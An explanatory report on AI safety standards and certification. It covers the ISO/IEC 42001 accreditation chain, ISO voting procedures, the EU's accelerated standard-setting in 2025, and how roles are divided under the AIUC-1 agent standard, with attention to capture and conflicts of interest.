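# Open AI Safety Standards and Third-Party Certification: Governance and the Risk of Capture

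## What are a standard, a certificate and an accreditation?

An AI safety standard is a document that sets out checkable requirements for an AI system or for the organisation that builds or uses one. In third-party certification, an independent firm, usually paid by the client, checks the client against these requirements and issues a certificate if it finds that they are met. Companies have used third-party certification for decades in factory quality control, electrical goods and information security, and since the end of 2023 they have also been able to use it for AI management, under an international standard. Customers, insurers and regulators can seldom inspect an AI developer themselves, so a certificate gives them some evidence about it. How useful that evidence is depends on what the requirements are and how strictly the certifier applied them.

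Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies based in Geneva. ISO publishes many documents jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which is why their titles begin with "ISO/IEC".

### Requirements and the people who check them

Many documents that people call standards cannot support a certificate because they only give advice. In ISO documents, "shall" introduces a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The public draft of ISO/IEC 17067, ISO's guide to running certification schemes, contains no "shall", so nobody could earn a certificate for following it (ISO, 2025). A conformance standard, by contrast, contains requirements worded so that an outsider can tell whether an organisation or product meets them. ISO/IEC 17007, a guide for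 drafters of such standards, includes the principle that results from different assessors should be comparable (ISO, 2026).

The draft guide on schemes recommends stating requirements as outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances where they apply. This is easier for some subjects than for others. A rule about the pressure a gas cylinder must withstand fits the advice well. But the main AI management standard requires a company to "select appropriate AI risk treatment options", which leaves the assessor to decide what is appropriate.

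Conformity assessment is the general name for showing whether something meets stated requirements. ISO (2020), in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, counts testing, inspection, audit and certification among its forms, and divides the work by who does it:

- In first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product or organisation. An AI developer that runs safety tests on its own model is doing this.
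- In second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest does the checking, such as a hospital that audits a software vendor before buying. ISO also puts consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators here.
- In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

Under ISO's definition, an assessment is still first-party if the developer hires an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. Payment is not part of the definition. ISO defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees can be independent in this sense and still have a reason to keep those clients happy.

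ISO calls it a declaration when a provider states that its own product conforms, and certification when a third party states that the product conforms. The third party is a certifier (formally, a certification body). Accreditation is a formal finding by another third party that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

Certification also needs rules for the checking itself: what the assessor examines, how often it returns, who may issue certificates and how clients may use the mark. ISO calls these rules a scheme, and the organisation responsible for them the scheme owner. The owner can be a government agency, a trade association, a certifier or a private company. A private company owns the scheme for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

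### One certificate, followed upwards

In January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certifier was Schellman, an American compliance firm. Schellman (2024) had reported four months earlier that it was the first certifier to win accreditation for this standard from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an accreditation body in the United States. The checks behind the certificate run like this:

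| Who checks | Whom | Against which rules | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schellman, the certifier | Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | Anthropic |
| ANAB, the accreditation body | Schellman | ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 (published July 2025) | Schellman |
| Accreditation bodies of other countries | ANAB | ISO/IEC 17011 | The accreditation bodies, through fees and dues |

At every link the money comes from the side under examination.

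ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. ISO (2023) defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. To conform, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its AI risks, choose measures against them (called controls), and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

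The organisation decides much of the content of its management system. It sets the system's boundaries and the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It selects its own controls and compares them with a reference list in an annex. It may omit a listed control if it records why in a document called the statement of applicability. One permitted reason is that its own risk assessment did not find the control necessary. Designated managers then approve whatever risk remains.

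Suppose two developers set very different limits on how much help with writing malware a model may give, and each writes down its criteria, applies them and keeps the records. Both could hold valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standard requires their risk assessments to cover consequences for individuals and societies, but it contains no threshold that an auditor could use to decide which developer's limit is right.

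The certifier works under two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. ISO (2025) published the AI requirements six months after Anthropic's announcement. The strictest of them concern conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if the audits are called "inspections" or "assessments". It may not outsource the certification work. It must carry liability cover in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be a large sum if a client is a large AI developer.

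The rules on competence are more modest. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience with AI systems, 24 hours of training in auditing, and some recent auditing practice. One year is not long for someone auditing a frontier AI company. However, the audit team as a whole must be competent to cover everything within the certificate's scope and able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A team leader normally needs experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had any such experience when the rules came out, so audits under the older information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, count instead during a transition period of up to two years.

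Before an audit, the certifier asks the client whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show the auditors. The certifier then judges whether it can audit adequately without that material. If not, the audit must wait until the client arranges access. Otherwise, the client may receive a certificate even though the auditors never saw the code.

The certifier audits in two stages, first reviewing documents and then checking that practice matches them, and returns later for surveillance audits. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, estimates that certification in Britain typically costs between £8,000 and more than £50,000, depending on the size of the organisation, with the certifier's audit fees as the largest item. The estimate is rough, but it gives the order of magnitude.

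ISO receives none of this money. It certifies no one and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. People who call a company "ISO certified" mean that another firm certified it against an ISO standard. ISO's income from the process comes from selling the texts, at 225 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) and 159 for ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025). ISO does not choose the certifiers either. In this system, ISO/IEC 17021-1 supplies most of the audit method that a scheme owner might otherwise write, and accreditation bodies assess whether certifiers are competent.

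Accreditation is usually organized nationally. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, describes a system with one body per member state, each officially recognized by its government. Certifiers can choose whether to seek accreditation, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. A firm can therefore sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without having been examined by an accreditation body, and the word "certified" will look the same on its client's website. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains that buyers can look up a certificate in IAF CertSearch, a public database that lists only accredited certifications.

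Accreditation bodies, at the top of the system, examine one another. Until the end of 2025, two international associations organised these evaluations, one mainly for certification and one for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to its letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Accreditation bodies that pass this peer evaluation can sign Global ACI's recognition arrangement, under which results from one country are accepted in the others.

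In practice, a certifier may still seek more than one accreditation. In March 2026 the certifier BSI (2026) announced that it had obtained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, in addition to those it already held from UKAS and the Dutch body RvA, and said that the new one would give the American market confidence. A certifier would have little reason to hold all three if buyers everywhere treated them as equivalent.

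### Management systems, products and test results

A management system certificate covers how an organisation works. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation rather than examine the details of particular applications. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. Anthropic's certificate is therefore evidence that the company had a working process for identifying and treating AI risks, within the scope it had defined. It does not show that any Claude model passed a safety test, or how a model behaves when someone tries to misuse it.

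Sellers of certificates sometimes overstate what certification shows. BSI's announcement presents accredited certification as a way to demonstrate that AI systems "are developed, deployed, and managed ethically, transparently, and with robust governance". A management audit can support the claim about governance, but it can't establish that the systems themselves behave ethically.

Product certification assesses the product itself, and certifiers follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 describes several kinds. In the simplest, the certifier examines one or more samples and certifies the type, but the certification does not cover items made afterwards. In a fuller kind, the certifier continues to take new samples from the factory or the market, and may also assess the production process or audit the management system.

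This works well for light bulbs, where the thousandth item closely resembles the first. But an AI developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools while the product name stays the same. The draft recommends that a scheme state how far a product may change before it needs a new assessment, and for AI that may be the hardest clause to write. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, drew a similar lesson from cybersecurity, where software that keeps changing is difficult to certify and more detailed certifications tend to go out of date sooner. Even a current product certificate covers only the requirements in its standard. If those concern accuracy and record-keeping, the certificate doesn't show whether the product would help a user make a weapon.

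A test result is narrower still. A laboratory determines some characteristic of an item by a set procedure and reports what it found. Under the draft guide, the report need not include a verdict, and any verdict applies only to the items tested. Much published evidence on AI safety has this form, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Of the three kinds of evidence, a test result bears most directly on what a system does. But it covers only the version, prompts and conditions tested, and someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough.

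ISO/IEC 42006 allows for a product scheme that incorporates an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate so that the same thing isn't checked twice, and product certifiers often rely on tests. A statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee, according to ISO's vocabulary, though buyers may overlook this.

### Three senses of "open"

People who call a standard open may mean that anyone can take part in writing it, that anyone can read it for free, or that anyone can use it without permission. A standard can be open in one of these senses but not another, as ISO/IEC 42001 is.

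Any organisation may build its management system around the standard without asking ISO, subject to the usual warning about patents (ISO had received no notice of relevant ones when it published). The text is less open, since readers must pay for it and the copyright notice forbids posting it on the internet without permission. The drafting is partly open, because national standards bodies take part through ISO's technical committees and an outsider who wants a say has to go through the body in their own country.

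A document's status can also change. The Greek national standards body put the whole June 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17067 online, where anyone could read it. ISO has since moved the text to a final draft for approval, and finished standards in this series are normally for sale.

Free access to a standard's text is especially valuable for certification, because outsiders who cannot read the requirements cannot judge whether a company deserved its certificate. When a government gives legal effect to a standard that is sold, as the EU does with some, the public has to pay to read something close to law.

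### Where the chain can fail

Capture occurs when an interested party steers a standard, or its enforcement, away from the public purpose and towards its own interests. It can happen in the committee that drafts the requirements, if the companies that must meet them do most of the writing. It can also happen at the certifier, because its clients pay its fees and can switch to another certifier.

Divergent interpretation arises between the standard and the certificate, when two certifiers apply the same requirement to the same facts and reach different verdicts, even if both act in good faith. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 warns that general rules, which let assessors choose their methods, can lead to significant differences between assessments. Very detailed rules make results more consistent, but the scheme then fits fewer cases and is slower to improve, which makes the choice difficult in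 a field that changes as fast as AI.

Fragmentation begins with the standards and their scheme owners. Several standards overlap, but a certificate under one does not substitute for a certificate under another. A company may therefore have to pay for several audits, while its customers struggle to compare the results. International recognition of accreditation does not solve this, because it applies to a named standard and scope. It can help an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Florida gain acceptance in Tokyo, but a buyer there who wants a certificate under another AI standard will still ask for another audit.

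## How is an AI safety standard proposed, consulted on and revised?

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee where each country has one vote. National standards bodies nominate experts, gather comments at home and cast their countries' votes. A country can join as an observer or as a participating member, which must vote on the committee's drafts. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the whole procedure in Part 1 of their Directives, whose latest edition is the first to apply one set of rules to both organisations.

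| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of those voting, plus experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No fixed period | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
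| Enquiry | National bodies consult at home, vote and comment | 12 weeks | A pass on two voting tests |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | A pass on the same two tests |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks | Nothing further |

The voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths, excluding time for drafting and answering comments. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

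### From proposal to committee draft

A national body, another committee or an international organisation with the closest form of liaison status can propose a new standard. An AI developer can't submit a proposal under its own name. The proposer has to justify the work, nominate a project leader and supply a first draft, or at least an outline.

Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support the proposal. At least four of the supporters must also nominate experts if the committee has up to 16 participating members, and at least five if it is larger. This blocks proposals that many countries support but too few will work on. A country that votes no must explain why, or its vote does not count, but the secretariat may not judge the explanation's merits.

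The experts then write a working draft. Once they agree on a text, the committee circulates it to national bodies for comment. ISO/IEC call this the principal stage for taking comments into account, and it is the best time to ask for a large change, since no country has yet voted on the wording. The chair can skip the stage if the experts already agree among themselves, but ISO/IEC advise against this where it might damage consensus or the quality of the document.

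A draft needs consensus to leave the committee stage. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached by a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. Under this definition, consensus need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders alone decide whether a draft has consensus.

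Suppose nearly every delegation accepts a draft that lets AI developers choose their own risk limits, but an international consumer organisation repeatedly objects. The leaders must first decide whether consumers are an important part of the interests concerned. If not, they record the objection and carry on. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but may go ahead even if they fail. When the leaders are in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter.

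### One ballot in numbers

The enquiry stage is the nearest thing in this system to a public consultation. ISO members make the draft available to as wide a range of people in their countries as they can, and the comments they receive form the basis of the national vote. A draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
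- no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments.

If 30 countries vote, all of them participating members, a draft with 22 votes for and 8 against fails. Its 73.3% support is above two-thirds, but the 26.7% voting against is over the one-quarter limit. If one country switched its vote to make the result 23 to 7, the share against would fall to 23.3% and the draft would pass. When only participating members vote, a draft therefore needs at least three-quarters of the votes, so the two-thirds condition has no effect.

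Countries that took no part in drafting a text can't push it through without enough support from those that did. If 12 participating members split 7 to 5 in favor of a draft and another 18 countries all vote yes, only 5 of the 30 votes are negative, well under a quarter. The draft still fails, because only 58.3% of the participating members support it.

Abstentions can also change the result. If one of the eight objectors had abstained in the ballot that failed by 22 to 8, the count would have been 22 to 7, with 24.1% against, and the draft would have passed. ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expert input or can't find consensus at home. This is a sensible way to prevent uninformed votes, but if a country's companies favour a draft and its consumer groups oppose it, the national body may well abstain, and the consumers' opposition then has no effect on the count.

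An objection must also be technical. If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager has to raise this with the country, and if the two can't agree, the technical management board deals with it. A country that thinks an AI standard tolerates too much risk would do well to object to a particular clause and propose different wording. A country also may not vote yes on condition that the committee makes certain changes. It can vote no and explain what is wrong, or vote yes and trust the committee to take its comments seriously.

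### What a comment can change

After the enquiry vote, the secretariat has 12 weeks to prepare a report with the result, every comment and its observation on each one. The committee must respond to all comments, but it doesn't have to accept any. If the draft passed and the committee makes no technical changes, the text can go straight to publication. If it does make technical changes, the countries vote again, either on a final draft or in a second, eight-week enquiry.

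The substance of a standard can no longer change at the final ballot. Countries may still comment, but the central office files their comments as "noted for future consideration" and the committee looks at them when it next reviews the standard.

The secretariat sends its report to the national bodies. Journalists may not attend meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on the positions that others took. An outsider who submitted a comment therefore depends on their national body to find out what happened to it.

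A national body can appeal within eight weeks if it thinks the committee broke the rules or made a decision that harms trade, safety, health or the environment. The appeal goes to the next level up and can eventually reach the governing council of ISO or IEC. Appeals about the content of drafts must also raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the standard continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote. Charities and companies have no right of appeal of their own.

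Eight weeks for comment at the committee stage is less time than it seems, because a national body has to circulate the draft, collect opinions from people with other jobs and agree on a position. Hosts may not charge for attending meetings and should normally offer remote access, which lowers the cost of taking part, but someone still has to pay for several years of an expert's time. A large AI company can assign an employee to a draft from start to finish, whereas a charity with one person working on AI policy has to choose which drafts to work on.

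International non-profit organisations with liaison status can also comment directly, but they can't vote. The committee must treat their comments like those of national bodies. To qualify, an organisation needs members and a process for reaching agreement among them. A small AI safety laboratory with staff but no members would have to go through its national body.

### Rules meant to keep the process fair

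The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives international standards a special status in trade law, and it has six principles for deciding which standards deserve it:

- Transparency: interested parties can see what is under way and have time to comment in writing.
- Openness: the standards bodies of all WTO members may take part.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region.
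- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets real regulatory and market needs.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating one another's work.
- Development: poorer countries get help to take part.

ISO and IEC wrote their procedures to satisfy these principles. Because the principles are trade rules, they mostly protect countries from one another. They don't limit how many of a country's experts may come from the companies the standard will cover.

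The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves the organisations that write American National Standards, and its *Essential Requirements* set the procedures they must follow. Anyone whom a standard directly and materially affects may take part, and no single interest may dominate. Balance usually means that no category of interest, such as producers, holds more than a third of the seats in the voting group for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. The number of seats open to AI developers could therefore depend on whether an AI standard counts as a safety standard.

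ANSI's other requirements resemble ISO's. The organisation must announce its project, consider written objections, reply to the people who made them and tell them how to appeal. A draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Unlike ISO, ANSI lets a person or group affected by the standard appeal without first persuading a national body, which matters a good deal to small organisations.

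The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works without formal votes or national delegations. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list. The chair looks for "rough consensus", which depends far more on whether the group has dealt with each objection on its merits than on how many people share it. Participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion without counting people. A single sound technical objection can hold up a widely supported draft until the group answers it, but repeating an answered objection should not, however many people do so.

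In theory, a company gains little under this method by filling the room with its employees. The method also suits engineers, who can often settle an argument by building the protocol and seeing whether it works. But many arguments about AI safety are about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, which a prototype can't settle. An IETF-style chair would have to rule on these questions of value, with no vote afterwards to check the decision. ISO's leaders have similar discretion at the committee stage, but countries vote afterwards.

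### Faster routes

ISO and IEC have their own shorter procedures. A committee can publish a Technical Specification on a subject that is still developing if two-thirds of participating members approve it in an eight-week vote. To meet an urgent market need, it can publish a Publicly Available Specification after an eight-week vote by simple majority. An outside organisation may already have published the document, so a privately written AI standard could in principle get the ISO name without an enquiry vote. It would have to become another type of document within six years or lapse. Both kinds of specification may contain requirements.

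In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, started a pilot to save time before the formal process begins. NIST gathers public input on a topic, writes a preliminary text called a zero draft and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. People can comment without joining a committee. Early topics included documentation for datasets and models, and testing and evaluation of AI systems.

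A zero draft fits well with ISO's rules, under which a proposer should try to bring a first draft. It doesn't shorten any of the later ballots, and a committee can rewrite or ignore it. But committees often find it easier to amend an existing text than to start again, so a comment to NIST on the zero draft may have more effect than a better comment made two years later.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private company, owns the AIUC-1 standard and revises it every quarter. It can publish a new release without a ballot of countries, whereas ISO's enquiry vote alone takes 12 weeks, almost a full quarter. AIUC issued a release on 15 July 2026 and keeps the requirements in a public registry.

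This pace is useful for a standard about agents. If researchers discover a new way to trick agents into misusing their tools, AIUC could require a defence within months, while an ISO committee might still be voting on whether to start work. But outsiders have less protection. ISO's rules entitle a national body to an answer to each comment and allow it to take a complaint to a higher authority. A private owner chooses whom to consult and how to reply, unless it binds itself to rules like ANSI's. AIUC also has a commercial interest in the result, which it discloses, because it issues the certificates.

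### Europe's October 2025 shortcut

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has cited one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, missed that date, and by the autumn several drafts were far behind schedule. At that time, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without agreed standards.

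A European draft normally goes to a public enquiry, where national members vote and comment. The committee considers the comments and revises the text, which the members then put to a formal vote. In the autumn of 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten this process.

They started by clearing the committee's agenda. On 30 September they postponed any new proposal without a direct link to the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation. Then, on 14–16 October, the boards adopted two more drastic measures:

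- They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- They allowed a draft that passes its enquiry vote to go directly to publication, without the formal vote.

Several key people involved in the work had already voiced opposition to the change by 23 October, according to *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) from the regulatory news service MLex. MLex described the change as handing the late standards to selected experts, a departure from the usual consensus-based process.

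On the same day, CEN and CENELEC (2025) defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and as a way to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. They said they had consulted the organisations that EU rules recognise as representing groups such as consumers and workers. The drafting group would draw on people who already knew the texts. Each draft would still go to its working group "for information and final comments" and then to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders.

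The case for hurrying was reasonable. JTC 21 had taken in a large number of experts, many of them new to drafting standards, and large groups find it hard to finish a text. Late standards also leave each company and certifier to work out for itself what the law requires.

CEN and CENELEC's defence that everybody can still comment at the enquiry is weaker when one takes the two October measures together. The working groups lose some control over the six drafts because they can comment on the drafting group's text but no longer write it. If the enquiry vote is positive and the boards skip the formal vote, the committee will deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. The current version could therefore be published with a serious flaw even if a trade union found it during the enquiry and the committee agreed that it was serious.

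ISO's rules also allow a committee to skip the last ballot, but only if it makes no technical changes after the enquiry. An ISO committee that accepts a technical objection can correct the text and put it to another vote. Under the European measure, someone who wants to change the first edition has to persuade enough national members to vote against the whole draft. Members may be reluctant to do that when the standard is already late.

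CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In October 2025 the draft on quality management systems, prEN 18286, was weeks away from its enquiry. The six delayed drafts still had to pass through the drafting group and the working groups before their own enquiries. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk requirements as part of a wider package, the digital omnibus. ETUC did not expect the package to affect JTC 21's work much (*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). But the proposed postponement weakened the argument for haste, which rested largely on the original August 2026 date.

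### When the text changes, what happens to the certificate?

Every ISO and IEC standard now has a stability date, the year until which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this can be at most five years after publication. Before that date, the committee has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard, and confirming it can keep it in force for up to another 12 years. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its stability date can be no later than 2028. The committee can start a revision sooner, but the new text must go through drafting, enquiry and approval like a new standard.

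A certifier that can't tell how to apply a requirement may ask for a clarification, and the responsible group has four weeks to reply after accepting the question. The reply can explain the requirement but can't change it. ISO and IEC can appoint a maintenance agency for standards that need frequent changes, or keep those standards as databases. Either approach might suit technical AI requirements better than a five-year review.

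When a standard is revised, the international accreditation associations normally set a transition period, during which existing certificates remain valid and certifiers move their clients to the new edition. When ISO and IEC revised their information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, companies had three years to switch. The drafters merged many of the 114 controls in the old edition's reference list and added some new ones, leaving 93. Until October 2025, two companies could both hold valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates after audits against different lists.

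This problem may arise early with the European standards. CEN and CENELEC said that if JTC 21 had set enquiry comments aside, it would begin preparing the next version immediately after publication. A company that organised its compliance around the first edition would then know from the start that a second was coming, which might correct faults commenters had already found.

A three-year transition would be unworkable with quarterly revisions, since it would leave certificates from 12 successive releases in circulation. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends that an assurance record identify the version of the criteria that the assessors used. This is good advice for AIUC-1 itself. In the submission's example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, human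 approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental, or optional, control. If a later release made it compulsory, a certificate from July 2026 would name the same standard but would not show whether the agent met the new requirement.

More buyers may soon need to check such details. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, partnered with AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

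The certified product can change too, and AIUC recommends reassessing an AI system after any material change, including a higher transaction limit. It generally prefers to retest only the affected parts if someone can show that the rest is unaffected. A bank considering an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate would therefore need to ask which release of the standard the auditor used and whether the agent still runs on the model that AIUC tested.

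## How is a standard kept separate from the firms that certify against it?

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests agents against it and issues the certificates, while ISO writes ISO/IEC 42001 and leaves certification to other organisations. Either arrangement can produce trustworthy certificates, but a buyer who relies on AIUC-1 depends much more on the conduct of one company.

A certification scheme involves seven necessary jobs and an optional one:

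- writing the standard;
- interpreting it when a requirement is unclear;
- approving certifiers;
- testing the product or gathering other evidence;
- deciding whether to issue the certificate;
- hearing appeals and complaints;
- suspending or withdrawing certificates;
- selling related services, such as advice, training, software or insurance (the optional one).

### What goes wrong when one body does two jobs

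| One body does this | and also this | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | Sells certificates | It drops a requirement that would-be clients keep failing, or favours checks that it can sell |
| Writes the standard | Approves certifiers | It keeps out competitors, and no outsider checks whether the approved firms are competent |
| Interprets the standard | Certifies | It settles an unclear point in a client's favour, and rival certifiers never hear of the ruling |
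| Tests | Decides on the certificate | Nobody takes a fresh look at the evidence, so a mistake in the test becomes a mistake in the certificate |
| Decides on the certificate | Hears appeals | The same people defend their own decision |
| Certifies | Withdraws certificates | Each withdrawal costs it a client and suggests that its first assessment was wrong |
| Advises | Certifies | It has to find fault with its own work |
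| Certifies | Insures | It may certify a doubtful product to sell a policy, though it also has a reason to avoid bad risks |

Advising and certifying the same client is probably the worst of these pairings. Suppose a firm designs the rule that stops a customer-service agent from refunding more than $500. If the firm then tests the agent and finds a way around the rule, it must tell the client that the rule it sold them doesn't work. The firm also may not look very hard for flaws, since its testers are likely to share the designers' assumptions.

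Withdrawing a certificate raises a different problem, because the certifier loses a fee and alarms its other clients. If a researcher shows that a certified agent reveals customers' records, a body with no income from that client can act more freely.

Having one organization both write a standard and certify against it has advantages. People who write a standard know what each test is supposed to catch, and if they also run the tests, they soon find out which requirements are useless. Clients deal with fewer organizations. And a new standard with a handful of customers would hardly bring in enough money to pay for a separate body to do each job.

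### The usual safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to put standard-setting and certification into separate legal entities. A parent company can give each its own directors, staff and accounts. This protects confidential information, but the parent still profits from both. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore extends its ban on advising clients to other companies under the certifier's control.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also separates individuals. Someone who has advised a client on its management system may not audit that client for two years afterward. The people who decide on a certificate must not have done the audit, and the people who handle an appeal must not have done either. These rules can help a certifier catch an auditor who has grown too friendly with a client. They protect less against pressure from the certifier's management, which employs everyone involved.

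Some certifiers set up an impartiality committee of outsiders, such as customers, regulators and consumer groups, to look for conflicts of interest. The committee's usefulness depends on what it can do when managers ignore it. In product certification, ISO/IEC 17065 gives the committee the right to report this to the authorities or the accreditation body.

EU law strengthens accreditation as an outside check by requiring national accreditation bodies to operate on a not-for-profit basis and forbidding them to compete with the certifiers they assess.

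Accreditation can make it less worrying for one organization to both publish a standard and certify companies against it. BSI, the British national standards body, does both. It publishes the British editions of ISO/IEC 42001 and of the rules for certifiers, and it certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including KPMG Australia. But other countries vote on the standard's text, BSI's competitors can certify against it, and accreditation bodies in three countries examine BSI's work, so BSI can't lower a requirement for a client on its own.

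The owner of a scheme can also license its trademark to every certifier that meets published conditions, which makes it harder to exclude a rival for being cheaper or stricter. Under American trademark law, the owner of a registered certification mark can lose the registration if it makes or markets the goods or services that carry the mark, or if it refuses to certify goods that meet its standard. These rules don't stop the owner from selling insurance to the companies it certifies.

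Finally, a public register lets buyers check a certificate without relying on the seller. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing, announced that companies in its STAR registry could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The Alliance also contributes to AIUC-1, so it isn't fully independent of the standard. Because adding the mark is voluntary, a missing mark might mean that a company failed certification, lost its certificate or never updated its entry. A register is much more informative if the certifier has to report every certificate, suspension and withdrawal.

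### Who does what under AIUC-1?

AIUC's arrangements have changed since its launch. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had raised $15 million to build insurance, audit and certification services for AI agents. Its investors included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. At that time AIUC presented the audits as its own work, telling Reinsurance News that it tested agents against AIUC-1 and that "these audits" identified vulnerabilities and quantified risk.

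In February 2026, Schellman, an outside firm, announced that it had become the first authorised auditor (Schellman, 2026). According to the announcement, which also quotes an AIUC co-founder, AIUC conducts the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the report.

Other descriptions are less clear. When the software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate in May 2026, it said that Schellman had "conducted" the certification, which readers could easily take to mean that Schellman both tested the agent and decided whether to certify it. *AIUC-1 Explained*, from Mindgard, a security-testing company with no role in the scheme, says the accredited auditor is responsible for performing the adversarial tests, in which testers attack an agent to see whether its defences hold. The auditors' own descriptions mostly support the February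 version. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers only an "operational controls audit", and Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* says the accounting firm sends its audit report to AIUC, which then issues the certificate.

AIUC, which owns the AIUC-1 standard, also approves its auditors. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser contrasts this with ISO/IEC 42001, where outside bodies accredit the certifiers.

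An auditor has to do more than sign a contract to be fully approved. It can start with provisional accreditation and gets full status after a witness audit, in which an assessor observes it at work. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity firm, announced provisional status in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. While it was still provisional, Sensiba listed the other auditors as Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Clients can choose among them, so no single auditor controls access to the certificate, but the auditors also have to compete for clients.

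| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC publishes it, and a consortium of security executives and technical contributors helps to develop it |
| Approving auditors | AIUC |
| Helping a client to fix gaps before the audit | AIUC's team, according to Schellman |
| Technical tests | AIUC |
| Gathering audit evidence and writing the report | An approved auditor that the client chooses |
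| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Arranging insurance | AIUC |
| Paying insured claims | Beazley, an established insurer, according to Mindgard |

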